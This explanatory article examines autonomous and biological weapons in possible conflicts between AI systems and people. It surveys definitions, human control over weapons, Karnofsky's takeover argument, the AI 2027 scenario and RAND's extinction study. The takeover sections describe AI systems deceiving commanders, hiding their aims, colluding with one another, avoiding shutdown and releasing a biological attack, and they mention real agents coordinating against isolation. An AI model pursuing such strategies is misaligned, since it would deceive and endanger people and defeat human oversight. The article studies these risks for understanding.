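# Autonomous and biological weapons used by AI systems in open conflict

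## What the question is and the terms it needs

AI systems could enter an armed conflict in two ways. People may use them to fight other people, as when one army fights another, a government fights rebels, or a terrorist group attacks a city. Or AI systems may fight people for their own aims, with no human side giving the orders. Both situations can involve autonomous and biological weapons, and both raise the worry that people will lose the means to stop the fighting before anyone wants to stop it.

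Much of the first situation already exists. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, according to *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That figure includes drones steered by remote control, so it does not measure autonomy. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Weapons that pick their own targets are already in service, though armed forces have mostly limited them to narrow jobs such as shooting down incoming missiles. AI models that help with biological research also exist, and researchers disagree about how much they would help someone who wanted a biological weapon.

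The second situation is hypothetical, because no AI system has gone to war with people on its own initiative. The case that one might do so is based on arguments about what such systems could do and on extrapolation from how current systems behave in tests.

"Open conflict" here means sustained, organised violence that both sides recognise as such. This excludes much of what people fear from AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys these fears. Some writers expect capable AI systems to take over. Others expect the economy, culture and the state to slowly stop responding to human wishes, without any violence. The paper itself argues that enough disruption can make people lose control even if no AI system gains it. Any of these could be a catastrophe, but only a takeover that AI systems carried out by organised force, against people who knew they were under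 attack, would be an open conflict.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on whether it looks like a robot. As Anews pointed out in a guide to the debate, many military drones are not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI. A landmine is a crude example of an autonomous weapon because, once laid, it explodes when someone steps on it.

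In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, describes how an autonomous weapon works. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors pick up heat, shape, movement or a radar signal. The weapon compares the reading with a "generalized target profile", a stored description of a type of thing, and strikes if the two match. The user has therefore chosen a description, but does not know exactly who or what will fit it, or when or where. The ICRC counts mines, some loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from missiles as autonomous weapons. It excludes decision-support systems (software that proposes targets or plans for people to decide on) and weapons whose only autonomy lies in navigation or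 in "locking on" to a target that somebody has already defined.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses nearly the same wording. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. Unlike the ICRC's definition, the directive does not cover mines. A less obvious difference is its related category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a particular model.

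A drone is flying at a column of tanks when jamming cuts its radio link. It finishes the attack alone using terminal guidance, software that steers it onto a target in the last part of its flight. If the pilot had marked one tank before the link was cut, the drone is not autonomous under either definition. Under the ICRC's definition it has locked on to a pre-defined target, and under the Pentagon's it is semi-autonomous. If the pilot had picked only the column and the software selected which vehicle to hit, the Pentagon would still call the drone semi-autonomous, because an operator selected the formation. It looks autonomous under the ICRC's definition, because the software matched a profile and no person chose the vehicle. Neither text discusses this case, so these classifications come from comparing the two definitions. If someone had sent the drone to hit any tank it found in a given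 area, both definitions would make it autonomous.

The definition of an autonomous weapon affects which weapons the Pentagon reviews. It requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding, apart from a few defensive and non-lethal uses. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so a drone that only ever picks its target from a column that an operator selected would skip the review. Two careful people using different definitions could also count very different numbers of autonomous weapons in the same war.

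Government experts have debated the same line under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty that is the main forum for negotiating on these weapons. Anews reported that states have just extended the talks by two years without committing themselves to a binding rule. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft since superseded, the experts had provisionally agreed that a weapon does not fall outside the category merely because a person set its target parameters. In September 2026 their chair went further, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The chair said a weapon is in the category only if the system picks from a class of targets, and not if the attackers had themselves identified the formation to be attacked. That appears to put the group closer to the American position on the tank column than to the ICRC's. The ICRC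 had welcomed the characterisation in the preceding draft as "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

The American wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to the summary in Small Wars Journal (2026). Critics of the existing categories fairly object that many weapons fit several of them, depending on the mode in which they operate (Lieber Institute, *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive*). For any given weapon, the useful question is what exactly a person had chosen before the machine took over.

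### The kill chain and the loop

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find, identify, track, decide, strike, and assess. The "critical functions" that the ICRC (2016) listed in a paper on autonomous weapons include most of these steps.

Suppose a surveillance drone detects something warm on a forest road (*find*). An analyst or a piece of software works out that it is a rocket launcher and not a timber lorry (*identify*), and the drone keeps it in view as it moves (*track*). The next step is to consider whether the launcher is a lawful target, who else is on the road, and whether the target is worth a munition (*decide*). The munition flies (*strike*), and a second look at the road shows whether the launcher still works (*assess*). If it does, the chain starts again.

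Machines can take over any of these steps, and the three "loop" terms describe where that leaves the person:

- With a **human in the loop**, the weapon strikes only after a person approves that strike. Software may have done all the finding, identifying and tracking, but the chain halts at *decide* until somebody agrees.
- With a **human on the loop**, the chain runs through *decide* and *strike* by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
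- With a **human out of the loop**, nobody can approve or stop the strike in time. The last human act was to switch the weapon on, perhaps before it had found anything.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to the American categories. Semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, supervised weapons have a human on the loop, and "full autonomy" means the human is out of the loop. The match is useful but slightly inexact, because the *Defense Primer* contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, while the Pentagon's glossary counts them as autonomous. A statement that a country has "no autonomous weapons" may therefore or may not rule out supervised ones, depending on which definition it uses.

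A weapon can also move from one category to another during a single flight. A supervised weapon that loses its link no longer has a supervisor, and jamming routinely cuts these links. A former Pentagon official writing in War on the Rocks cited the disruption of remotely piloted weapons in Ukraine as a reason armed forces need AI-enabled ones. Supervision also requires being able to intervene in time, so a supervisor with half a second to react is out of the loop in practice. Even a person who must approve every strike may add little if they accept whatever the system proposes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

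### Four ways to step in

The loop terms describe one moment in an attack, so they miss some of the ways people can stop a war machine. Human intervention here means approving a strike, vetoing it, recalling or disabling the weapon, or refusing to serve.

Approval and veto both apply to a single strike, but they differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is distracted or dead, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while a weapon subject only to a veto does. Switching from one to the other therefore reverses the default, though it may look like a small change in procedure.

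An order to recall or disable a weapon acts on the weapon itself. It can be given at any point after activation, even before a target appears, but it works only if the weapon receives it and carries it out. Directive 3000.09 requires clear procedures for switching functions off, and the CCW draft of December 2025 called for states to ensure timely deactivation, a self-destruct mechanism or both. These provisions are meant for weapons that malfunction, and a system working to keep itself running would be harder to stop.

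Refusing to serve is the oldest of the four. A pilot may decline to fly, a technician may refuse to load a munition, or a general may ignore an order. Refusal requires no radio link and can halt a whole campaign, but it works only while the campaign depends on those people. If an army replaces a thousand soldiers with machines and ten technicians, it has 990 fewer people who could refuse.

The drone over the tank column shows that some of the four can be present without the others. If the pilot marks a tank and then loses the link, the attack counts as "in the loop" because a human approved the strike. But the pilot can no longer veto it or call the drone back, even if the tank's crew climbs out with their hands up.

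### Biological weapons

A biological weapon is a disease-causing organism or toxin used to harm people, animals or plants. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, though it has no body to verify that states comply. The International Committee of the Red Cross says that an autonomous weapon that was also a biological weapon would fall under the same ban and under the customary law that applies to every state.

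Nobody can recall a biological weapon once it is released, because an organism cannot receive orders. A drone, by contrast, may have a communications link, a battery that runs down or a self-destruct charge. Of the four kinds of intervention, only those that come before a biological weapon's release remain possible, which in practice means refusing to make or use it. After release, people can only defend themselves.

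The other difference is that disease does not harm machines. A human attacker who releases an infectious agent puts their own side at risk, which is one reason to hold back. An AI system fighting for itself might still need the people who run power stations and repair hardware, so how much weaker that reason would be depends on how well the system could manage without them.

### AI systems with aims of their own

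A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour they can measure, so it may learn to pursue something other than what they had in mind, and the difference may show up only when the system meets a new situation or gains new powers. Chin and colleagues note that the literature commonly separates misalignment from misuse. A commander who orders a drone to hit a civilian bus is misusing it. A drone that hits the bus because its sensor mistook it for an armoured vehicle has malfunctioned. A misaligned drone would recognise the bus, have no order to attack it, and attack because doing so served some aim it had picked up in training. Misalignment covers small faults as well as large ones, and most misaligned systems would cause minor problems long before they became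 hostile. According to the ICRC, a human always takes the decision to launch today's weapons, which would stop being true in the second situation.

### Four positions, and the facts that divide them

Some writers hold that AI systems could defeat humanity by force. Others answer that killing or subduing billions of people spread across the planet would be very hard, for machines as well as people. Many in the armed forces argue that they need faster weapons, because communication links fail and enemies will not wait, and that commanders can stay in charge of them. The ICRC and a large number of states want binding limits before such weapons spread, including a ban on those that target people.

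These positions rest partly on values, but much of the disagreement is about facts:

- How much of the fighting do machines already do by themselves, and at which steps of the kill chain?
- Can people still approve, veto, recall or refuse in the time and conditions that real combat allows?
- Would AI systems act against the people who operate them, and how good is the evidence from tests?
- If an AI system and humans wanted incompatible things, would that lead to war, or to something quieter such as bargaining or covert influence?
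- How far does AI help people to make biological weapons, compared with what they could manage using the internet and ordinary expertise?
- Could defenders detect a biological attack and contain it before it did irreversible damage?

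## The case that AI systems could defeat humanity by force

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat the combined forces of the whole world. By "defeat" he means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, not that they could subtly manipulate people. He leaves for later the question of why AI systems would attack. Instead, he asks who would win if people, "for some weird reason", kept building AI systems that plan and do research about as well as humans and that cooperate to overthrow humanity.

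He takes the questions in that order because very few things could end civilisation if they tried. If AI systems are among them, he thinks the burden of proof falls on whoever calls them safe. The drawback is that showing AI systems could win a hypothetical war doesn't show how likely that war is.

An older version of the argument relies on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. As Karnofsky summarises it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a system that could redesign itself, break into software all over the world, get rich, out-plan its opponents and invent weapons that are cheap to build and strong enough to beat armies. Anyone who doubts that intelligence alone can achieve so much can reject this argument. Karnofsky assumes only that AI systems can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and argues that they would win because there would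 be so many of them.

### How many copies there could be

Developers need far more computing power to train an AI system than to run it. When training ends, the same chips can run copies of the system. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take about $10^{30}$ calculations and that running one copy would take about $10^{14}$ per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives $10^{16}$ seconds, or roughly 300 million years of work, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. The number of copies would be over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

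He treats this as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could look for ways to run more copies on the hardware they had, which might take the total into the billions.

The inputs are old, however. They come from Ajeya Cotra's report estimating the computing power human-level AI would need, and Karnofsky adjusted them to fit an arrival around 2036. More recent estimates start from the language models companies run. They count the tokens, or word fragments, that these models read and write, and convert them into days of human work.

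Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025) estimated that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI could run 80 million digital workers. But GPT-5, its main model at the time, often needed many more tokens than a person to finish a job. Judging by software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5 used between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a day's work, which reduces the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. It also noted that a method closer to Karnofsky's, dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, gives only about 100,000.

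*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, gives the newest estimate: the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. It divides 10 trillion tokens a day by 500,000 tokens per researcher-day. The paper follows Epoch AI's method, so the rough agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than if they had used different methods.

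Twenty million is perhaps a fifteenth of Karnofsky's number, but it would still be around ten times the size of the US armed forces. It is also based on the chips that one company has today, ten years before the date he assumed. Both newer estimates come with a large condition, though, because Epoch AI counted only work that AI can already do, and Chan and colleagues assumed that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as current ones. They also report that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, misrepresent their work and fail at research problems that experienced people can solve.

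Thinking speed would add to the advantage AI systems get from their numbers. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run between 600,000 and a million copies of a superintelligent AI (the forecast's table and summary give different figures), each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. That would equal the thinking time of 30 to 50 million people. Dean says this part of the forecast depends heavily on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario he wrote it for.

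High running costs could shrink all these numbers. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a post written after OpenAI announced its o3 model, noted that o3 could cost about $3,000 per test task at its most expensive setting. If the first human-level systems are like that, the post argues, Karnofsky's swarm becomes much less plausible. A commenter replied that developers would use the expensive answers to train a successor that reaches the same level cheaply. Past price trends support the commenter. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year, depending on the task. If the first human-level systems cost a hundred times more to run than Chan and colleagues assume, their 20 million researchers would become 200,000, but even at the slowest of those rates the number would return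 to 20 million in a little over two years. High costs would give people some time, but probably not a permanent advantage.

Karnofsky's feedback loop, in which AI systems find ways to run ever more AI systems, is less certain. Research gets harder as people use up the easy discoveries, but each discovery also enlarges the automated workforce. Chan and colleagues describe the balance between these two effects with a number, $r$. Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Estimates from three fields of AI research put $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values, with research fully automated and no other obstacles, AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half. For two of the three fields, however, the range of uncertainty extends below 1, and nobody knows whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop the process.

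### From software to force

Karnofsky agrees that defeating humanity would be harder for twenty million AI remote workers because they would lack military force and people could switch off their servers. He says they would first need an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories without anyone shutting them down.

AI systems might get a safe place to operate through human allies, whom they could win over with money, promises, deception or threats. The allies would rent the servers and buy the land in their own names, so the authorities might see nothing odd. The AI systems might also stay on a company's own servers and pretend to be doing the company's work. Once they had a safe place, they could make money by trading or by selling inventions, and spend it on more computing power and more factories.

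AI systems could get weapons through military automation. Karnofsky expects people to put them in charge of many robots, drones and aircraft because doing so is advantageous. In that case, defending a piece of territory "could be pretty straightforward" for the AI systems. If people don't give them this control, they could build their own weapons, make a deal with a government that wants their help, or hack enough computer systems to disable everyone else's equipment.

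The first of these routes depends on how many people a weapon needs. An AI system that has broken into the army's network could use a thousand tanks that fight by themselves, but crewed tanks would be of little use to it because the crews can refuse. Requiring a person to approve each strike helps only if the software cannot forge or bypass the approval.

By this stage the headquarters might be strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. Governments might also be unsure what it was for. When it went on the offensive, AI systems elsewhere could join in. People could switch off the ones they caught, but would then have to fight without much help from their own servers and robots.

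Karnofsky thinks that running only a few copies of human-level AI would not remove the danger, because most of the world's computing power would then be available to the first system that escapes, with little competition for it. He compares this situation to dry tinder waiting for a spark, an image he takes from the researcher Carl Shulman.

Three objections come up often enough that he answers them briefly.

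Karnofsky answers the objection that AI systems have no bodies by saying that they could recruit people and operate robots at a distance. He compares them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and says we would be right to worry about those people. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar answer in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks the reader to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or design new robots, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. The last point is a good one, since most soldiers never meet the person who ordered the war. But soldiers believe that the order comes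 from a legitimate government, and an AI system would need either to fake that or to find people who did not care.

Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments would not protect people if the AI systems on all sides shared an interest in defeating humans and were willing to work together. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI systems against the total strength of people. In many other stories about military technology, he says, it is reasonable to reply that no one can overpower the rest when many have the technology.

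*We would see it coming.* He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of success. AI systems waiting for such a chance would mostly behave well in the meantime, and a few isolated incidents would not make the whole world stop using a profitable technology.

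### Why an attacker might want both weapons

Karnofsky mentions that a hostile population of AI systems might develop biological weapons and military robots, but he doesn't give them separate roles, even though they would do different jobs.

Disease doesn't harm machines, so an AI system could spread it without the risk to its own side that makes human attackers hesitate. Disease also leaves intact the power stations, factories and computing centres that an AI system would need afterwards. A bombing campaign that killed as many people would destroy much of this infrastructure.

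Disease cannot hold territory. Some people would survive because they were isolated, protected or lucky, and a small group with explosives can badly damage a computing centre or its power lines. An attacker would need something to guard those places and deal with the survivors, and armed machines could do both. Without disease, the machines would have to beat armies across every inhabited part of the world, and their factories would have to replace the losses. If most people were already dead or ill, a far smaller force might be enough.

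Machines still depend on people for repairs and electricity, so an AI system that killed those people in 2026 would soon lose power itself. Disease therefore becomes a useful weapon for an AI system only after robots can do this work, or if the system can keep enough workers alive and obedient. This dependence gives an AI system a strong reason not to attack early, but that reason weakens as people hand more of the work over to robots.

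### How AI 2027 combines them

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows this order closely. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI systems to build better ones, and by September 2027 it has built Agent-4, a system whose aims differ from the company's. An older AI that monitors Agent-4 reports signs of sabotage, and somebody leaks the safety team's memo to a newspaper. A committee of company and government representatives considers the evidence and votes six to four to keep using Agent-4, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind. *AI 2027* also has a second ending, in which the company slows down and people stay in control.

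After the vote, Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve its own aims. Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons and promises them a way to resist those weapons. The commanders set aside their discomfort at taking humans out of the loop. AI systems in Beijing make the same case to the Chinese leadership. Both countries give AI-run factories special economic zones with few rules, and by the end of 2028 the factories produce a million robots a month.

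The two AI systems then arrange a peace. They propose to replace themselves with a single successor that they have designed together, supposedly to care about both countries. People see the deal as arms control, but the successor pursues the two systems' own aims. It waits while the robot economy grows and people come to trust it. In 2030 it decides that humans are in the way, kills most of them with a biological attack, and uses drones to kill the survivors.

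By then the robots no longer need people, so the problem described above does not apply. People also do much of the attacker's work by building the armies and robot factories and removing themselves from decisions. They do this because each government fears the other more than it fears its own AI. Agent-5 considers an open coup in late 2027 but decides against it because humans might still be able to shut it down.

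The ending is barely an open conflict in the sense used here, because most people die before they know they are under attack and there is no real campaign. Karnofsky's scenario of a headquarters on defended territory, with both human and machine fighters, would look much more like a war. Neither account treats years of battle between humans and robots as the attacker's preferred plan. In both, the AI systems avoid fighting until they are confident of winning.

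A scenario as detailed as AI 2027 is almost certain to be wrong in its particulars, as AI 2027 itself acknowledges. It compares guessing the strategy of a superhuman system to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player, and its writers say they are not particularly attached to this version. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), one of the co-authors said that working through specific hypotheses was valuable even when any given one is unlikely. The timeline matched Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. That median had moved later by the time they published, although they still thought the scenario's year was among the likeliest. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, which is a thin source, the team has since judged that progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. A delay of that size would change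 the scenario's dates but would not affect its argument.

### What has to be true

The case rests on four premises: that there would be enough AI systems, that they could gain the means to use physical force, that they could hide their intentions long enough, and that they would act together.

The premise about the number of AI copies is fairly well supported. Estimates run from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions, most of that range is large enough for Karnofsky's argument, and computing power is still growing. It is still uncertain whether each copy could do everything a skilled person can.

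Physical force is harder to obtain. AI 2027 supports its robot build-up with comparisons to the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make tanks and aircraft, and to today's car plants, which produce about their own weight in vehicles in less than a year. These comparisons suggest that fast growth is possible once the robots work well, but they do not show how quickly anyone could get from today's robots to ones that can run a mine or repair a power station. Chan and colleagues, who take the dangers of advanced AI very seriously, acknowledge that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains. An attacker would find it difficult to build its own industry in secret. It would have an easier job if it could wait for people to build the industry, which is why both accounts rely on governments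 and companies to supply the robots.

The AI systems need to conceal only enough to prevent a decisive response. In AI 2027 the warning reaches the front page, and Karnofsky's headquarters could operate in plain sight as long as nobody was sure what it intended. The concealment might not have to last very long if the systems grow stronger quickly, but a ten-year wait for the robots would give them more time to make a mistake.

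The premise that AI systems would act together matters most, because the other three depend on it. The total number of AI systems in the world measures one side's strength only if they are all on that side. Automated weapons are available to the attacker only if the AI systems running them defect. And secrets are much easier to keep from human overseers if the AI systems helping those overseers don't reveal them.

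Yet Karnofsky argues least for this premise. He assumes it at the start, and in a footnote he suggests that AI systems could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to each other. That would let them communicate, but it would not give them a reason to agree. Copies of a single model may well have the same aims, but models from rival companies may not, and each would have to trust the others not to betray it to humans. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated over a makeshift message board, which is some evidence that AI systems will cooperate without permission. But those agents belonged to one company and were working on the same set of tests, so the incident is weak evidence that models from rival companies would cooperate.

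AI 2027 describes how two AI systems with different aims could cooperate. They build a successor that is bound to a compromise between them, then gradually replace themselves with it, each checking that the other complies. AI 2027 says that nobody could build such a successor today, but that it would become easy once someone had worked out how to give a superintelligent system exactly the aims they want. The scenario also contains a counterexample to cooperation between AI systems, because the older Agent-3 is the first to give Agent-4 away.

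If some AI systems stayed loyal, they could guard the servers, search for the hidden headquarters and fly drones for the human side. The war might still be terrible, but with AI systems on both sides, Karnofsky's comparison of total AI strength with total human strength would no longer settle who wins. Amodei's "country of geniuses" avoids this difficulty by putting all the copies in one place. He thinks such a country would have a "fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to, and regards whether it would choose to as the key question. Chan and colleagues avoid the difficulty another way. They say that checks between states and companies work only while no single actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. One system with a large enough lead would not need its rivals to cooperate. But a system that far ahead of every other AI system and every army would be close to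 the superintelligence that Karnofsky wanted his argument to do without.

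## The case that such a defeat is very hard

Karnofsky compares the total strength of AIs with that of humans, treating the war as a contest between two populations. Sceptics reply that people live all over the planet, that machines cannot yet run without them, and that intelligence alone does not put anyone in command of an army. The best-known sceptical study examines whether AI could kill everyone, which is a harder task than the one Karnofsky considers.

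### Could AI kill everyone?

People have asked that question for years, and it returned to the headlines in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic warned that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) described two broad paths to catastrophe, in which people either turn very powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Three researchers at RAND, an American research organisation best known for its cold war work on nuclear strategy, had already looked for the details. Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025.

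Michael Vermeer explained the team's method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, however many people died.

The nine nuclear-armed states together have more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that even if AI fired them all, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (the cooling that follows when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight). People are too numerous and too spread out for the warheads to hit them all directly. Even strikes on the areas with the most fuel would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are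 too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

RAND's report, quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), describes three ways AI could cause nuclear war. A government could give AI a role in nuclear decisions, AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or faked technical data, or it could break into the systems that control the weapons. The report found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. This finding doesn't mean that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war, and Vermeer says such a war would be cataclysmic.

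The team took disease more seriously, although Vermeer uses it to show how hard it would be to cause human extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave one person in 10,000 alive, or more than 800,000 people. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000 people alive, a disease would have to spare only about one person in 1.6 million.

The total is a little misleading, though, because it also matters where the survivors are. If one in 10,000 people survived, a city of a million would have a hundred survivors, scattered among the dead and without electricity or hospitals. Five thousand people who already live together on a remote island would have much better prospects.

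Vermeer's team thought that a biological attack could probably kill nearly everyone it reached. Reaching everyone would be harder, because some communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the attacker would have to find and kill them in some other way. The team could not determine whether such an attack was a likely route to extinction, but did not rule it out.

The team's other scenario is a deliberate overheating of the planet. Ordinary global warming, even if AI sped it up, would leave habitable places near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, would leave people nowhere to live. The report calls this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the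 team's hypothesis, but adds that what AI would contribute is unclear. An attacker would have to run a chemical industry on that scale while hiding its purpose from international monitors.

Across the three scenarios, the team found four things that AI would need:

- It would need extinction as an objective, because none of the scenarios could happen by accident.
- It would need control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
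- It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to escape detection for long enough.
- It would have to keep running after the people who maintain it had died, because killing the last survivors would take further work.

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if AI lacked any of these. He also says somebody could plausibly build a system with all four, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that extinction would be immensely challenging to bring about, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it.

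The study's limits make this less reassuring than it sounds. It covers only the threats that its three authors chose, and it mostly examines them one at a time. The report concedes that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so no single method would have to kill everybody, and that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The four requirements also overlap, since an AI system that was very good at persuading people could use those people to gain control of physical systems and keep its own hardware working.

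Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent gases, improving pandemic surveillance and investing in AI safety research. He opposes shutting AI development down as a precaution because people greatly value the benefits they expect from it. His opposition is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and someone could reject it while accepting every number in the study.

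### What machines still need people for

An AI system that killed everyone tomorrow would probably destroy itself. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, centres its argument on this point, because winning a conflict takes more than making the other side lose. Power stations need operators and their parts break, so the electricity would fail long before the chips that run AI wore out. Those chips last about five to seven years, and their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and they are in different parts of the world. Much of what their engineers know is unwritten, and new engineers learn it through apprenticeship. RAND also says in its report that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down" (quoted in The Sociable).

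A very capable system might be able to learn all these jobs, but AI Impacts argues that it could not be confident of its skills until it had practised them, and that this practice would be conspicuous. An AI system making its own chips or maintaining its own electric grid would be far easier to notice than one lying about its aims. The system might instead force or persuade the existing experts to keep working, but they are numerous and live in many countries, so this would be harder than winning over a small group it had chosen.

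The argument applies only to an attacker that cares about its own future. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people commit murder and then kill themselves, and that an AI system without long-term aims might do something similar. Such a system would also have less reason to seek power, so the usual argument for expecting an attack would be weaker.

Defenders of the takeover case reply that the attacker could start very small. A catastrophe would leave behind many abandoned cars, chips and solar panels, and the panels would keep working for 25 years or more. A single robot under an AI system's remote control might build a second from salvaged parts, the two could then build two more, and so on. The system might also make chips by slow methods that are too expensive for any company to use. Today's supply chains are complicated partly because companies want huge quantities of goods at low prices,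 and an AI system with decades to spare could manage with simpler ones.

Whether this would work depends on how fast the robots multiply compared with how fast they break. If their number doubled every three months, one robot would become a million in five years, which is about when the first chips would start to wear out. If it doubled once a year, there would be 32. Sceptics doubt that it would double at all, because a robot built from car parts would be clumsier and less reliable than the robot that built it, and the original would wear out from the work. Spare chips from warehouses would keep the robots running longer but would not fix worn-out mechanical parts. A factory with a thousand working robots would be a much better starting point than a single robot. Even so, an AI system that could wait until robots ran the whole economy would take a large and unnecessary risk by attacking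 earlier.

### How long it would have to wait

Ajeya Cotra, whose work supplied Karnofsky's figures, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, said such a population might be possible within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

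In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks that robots mainly lack good enough software, which is improving quickly, while Lee thinks their bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands can sense pressure and apply the right amount of force, and human bodies heal and can work for decades. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week would not be worth buying. Lee also recalls writing six years ago that simple delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked well and the company that makes them has grown, but they still aren't everywhere.

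Whether robots could keep the world's AI systems running depends heavily on repairs. Cotra assumes that factories now make about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. If production doubled every year, they would have built about 20 million after ten doublings. She guesses that tens of millions of people keep these systems running, so 20 million robots might be roughly enough if they could do the work and lasted for years. If they lasted only a week, nearly all of them would be waiting for repairs.

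Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is usually cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. The remaining work would be spread around the world, so a mine in Chile that occasionally needs a person would need someone in Chile. He also imagines every worker in the chip industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that chip factories cannot keep up with demand, so companies have a strong reason to automate them, and AI systems would learn the unwritten skills in the process. Cotra adds that systems that are good at learning could work out the rest by trial and error.

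The stage that matters most may come before full self-sufficiency. Lee accepts that a decade or more before robots can replace everyone, AI could in theory run a society by giving orders through earpieces to people wearing cameras. He thinks this would take far more than a thousand people and hopes they would refuse. Cotra thinks the number could fall to thousands, with robots doing most of the physical work. An attacker could then rely on a small group of people who had joined it willingly or under threat. Neither has measured the number, and Cotra wants someone to map the whole chain and track how many people it still needs.

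### Who gives AI systems power

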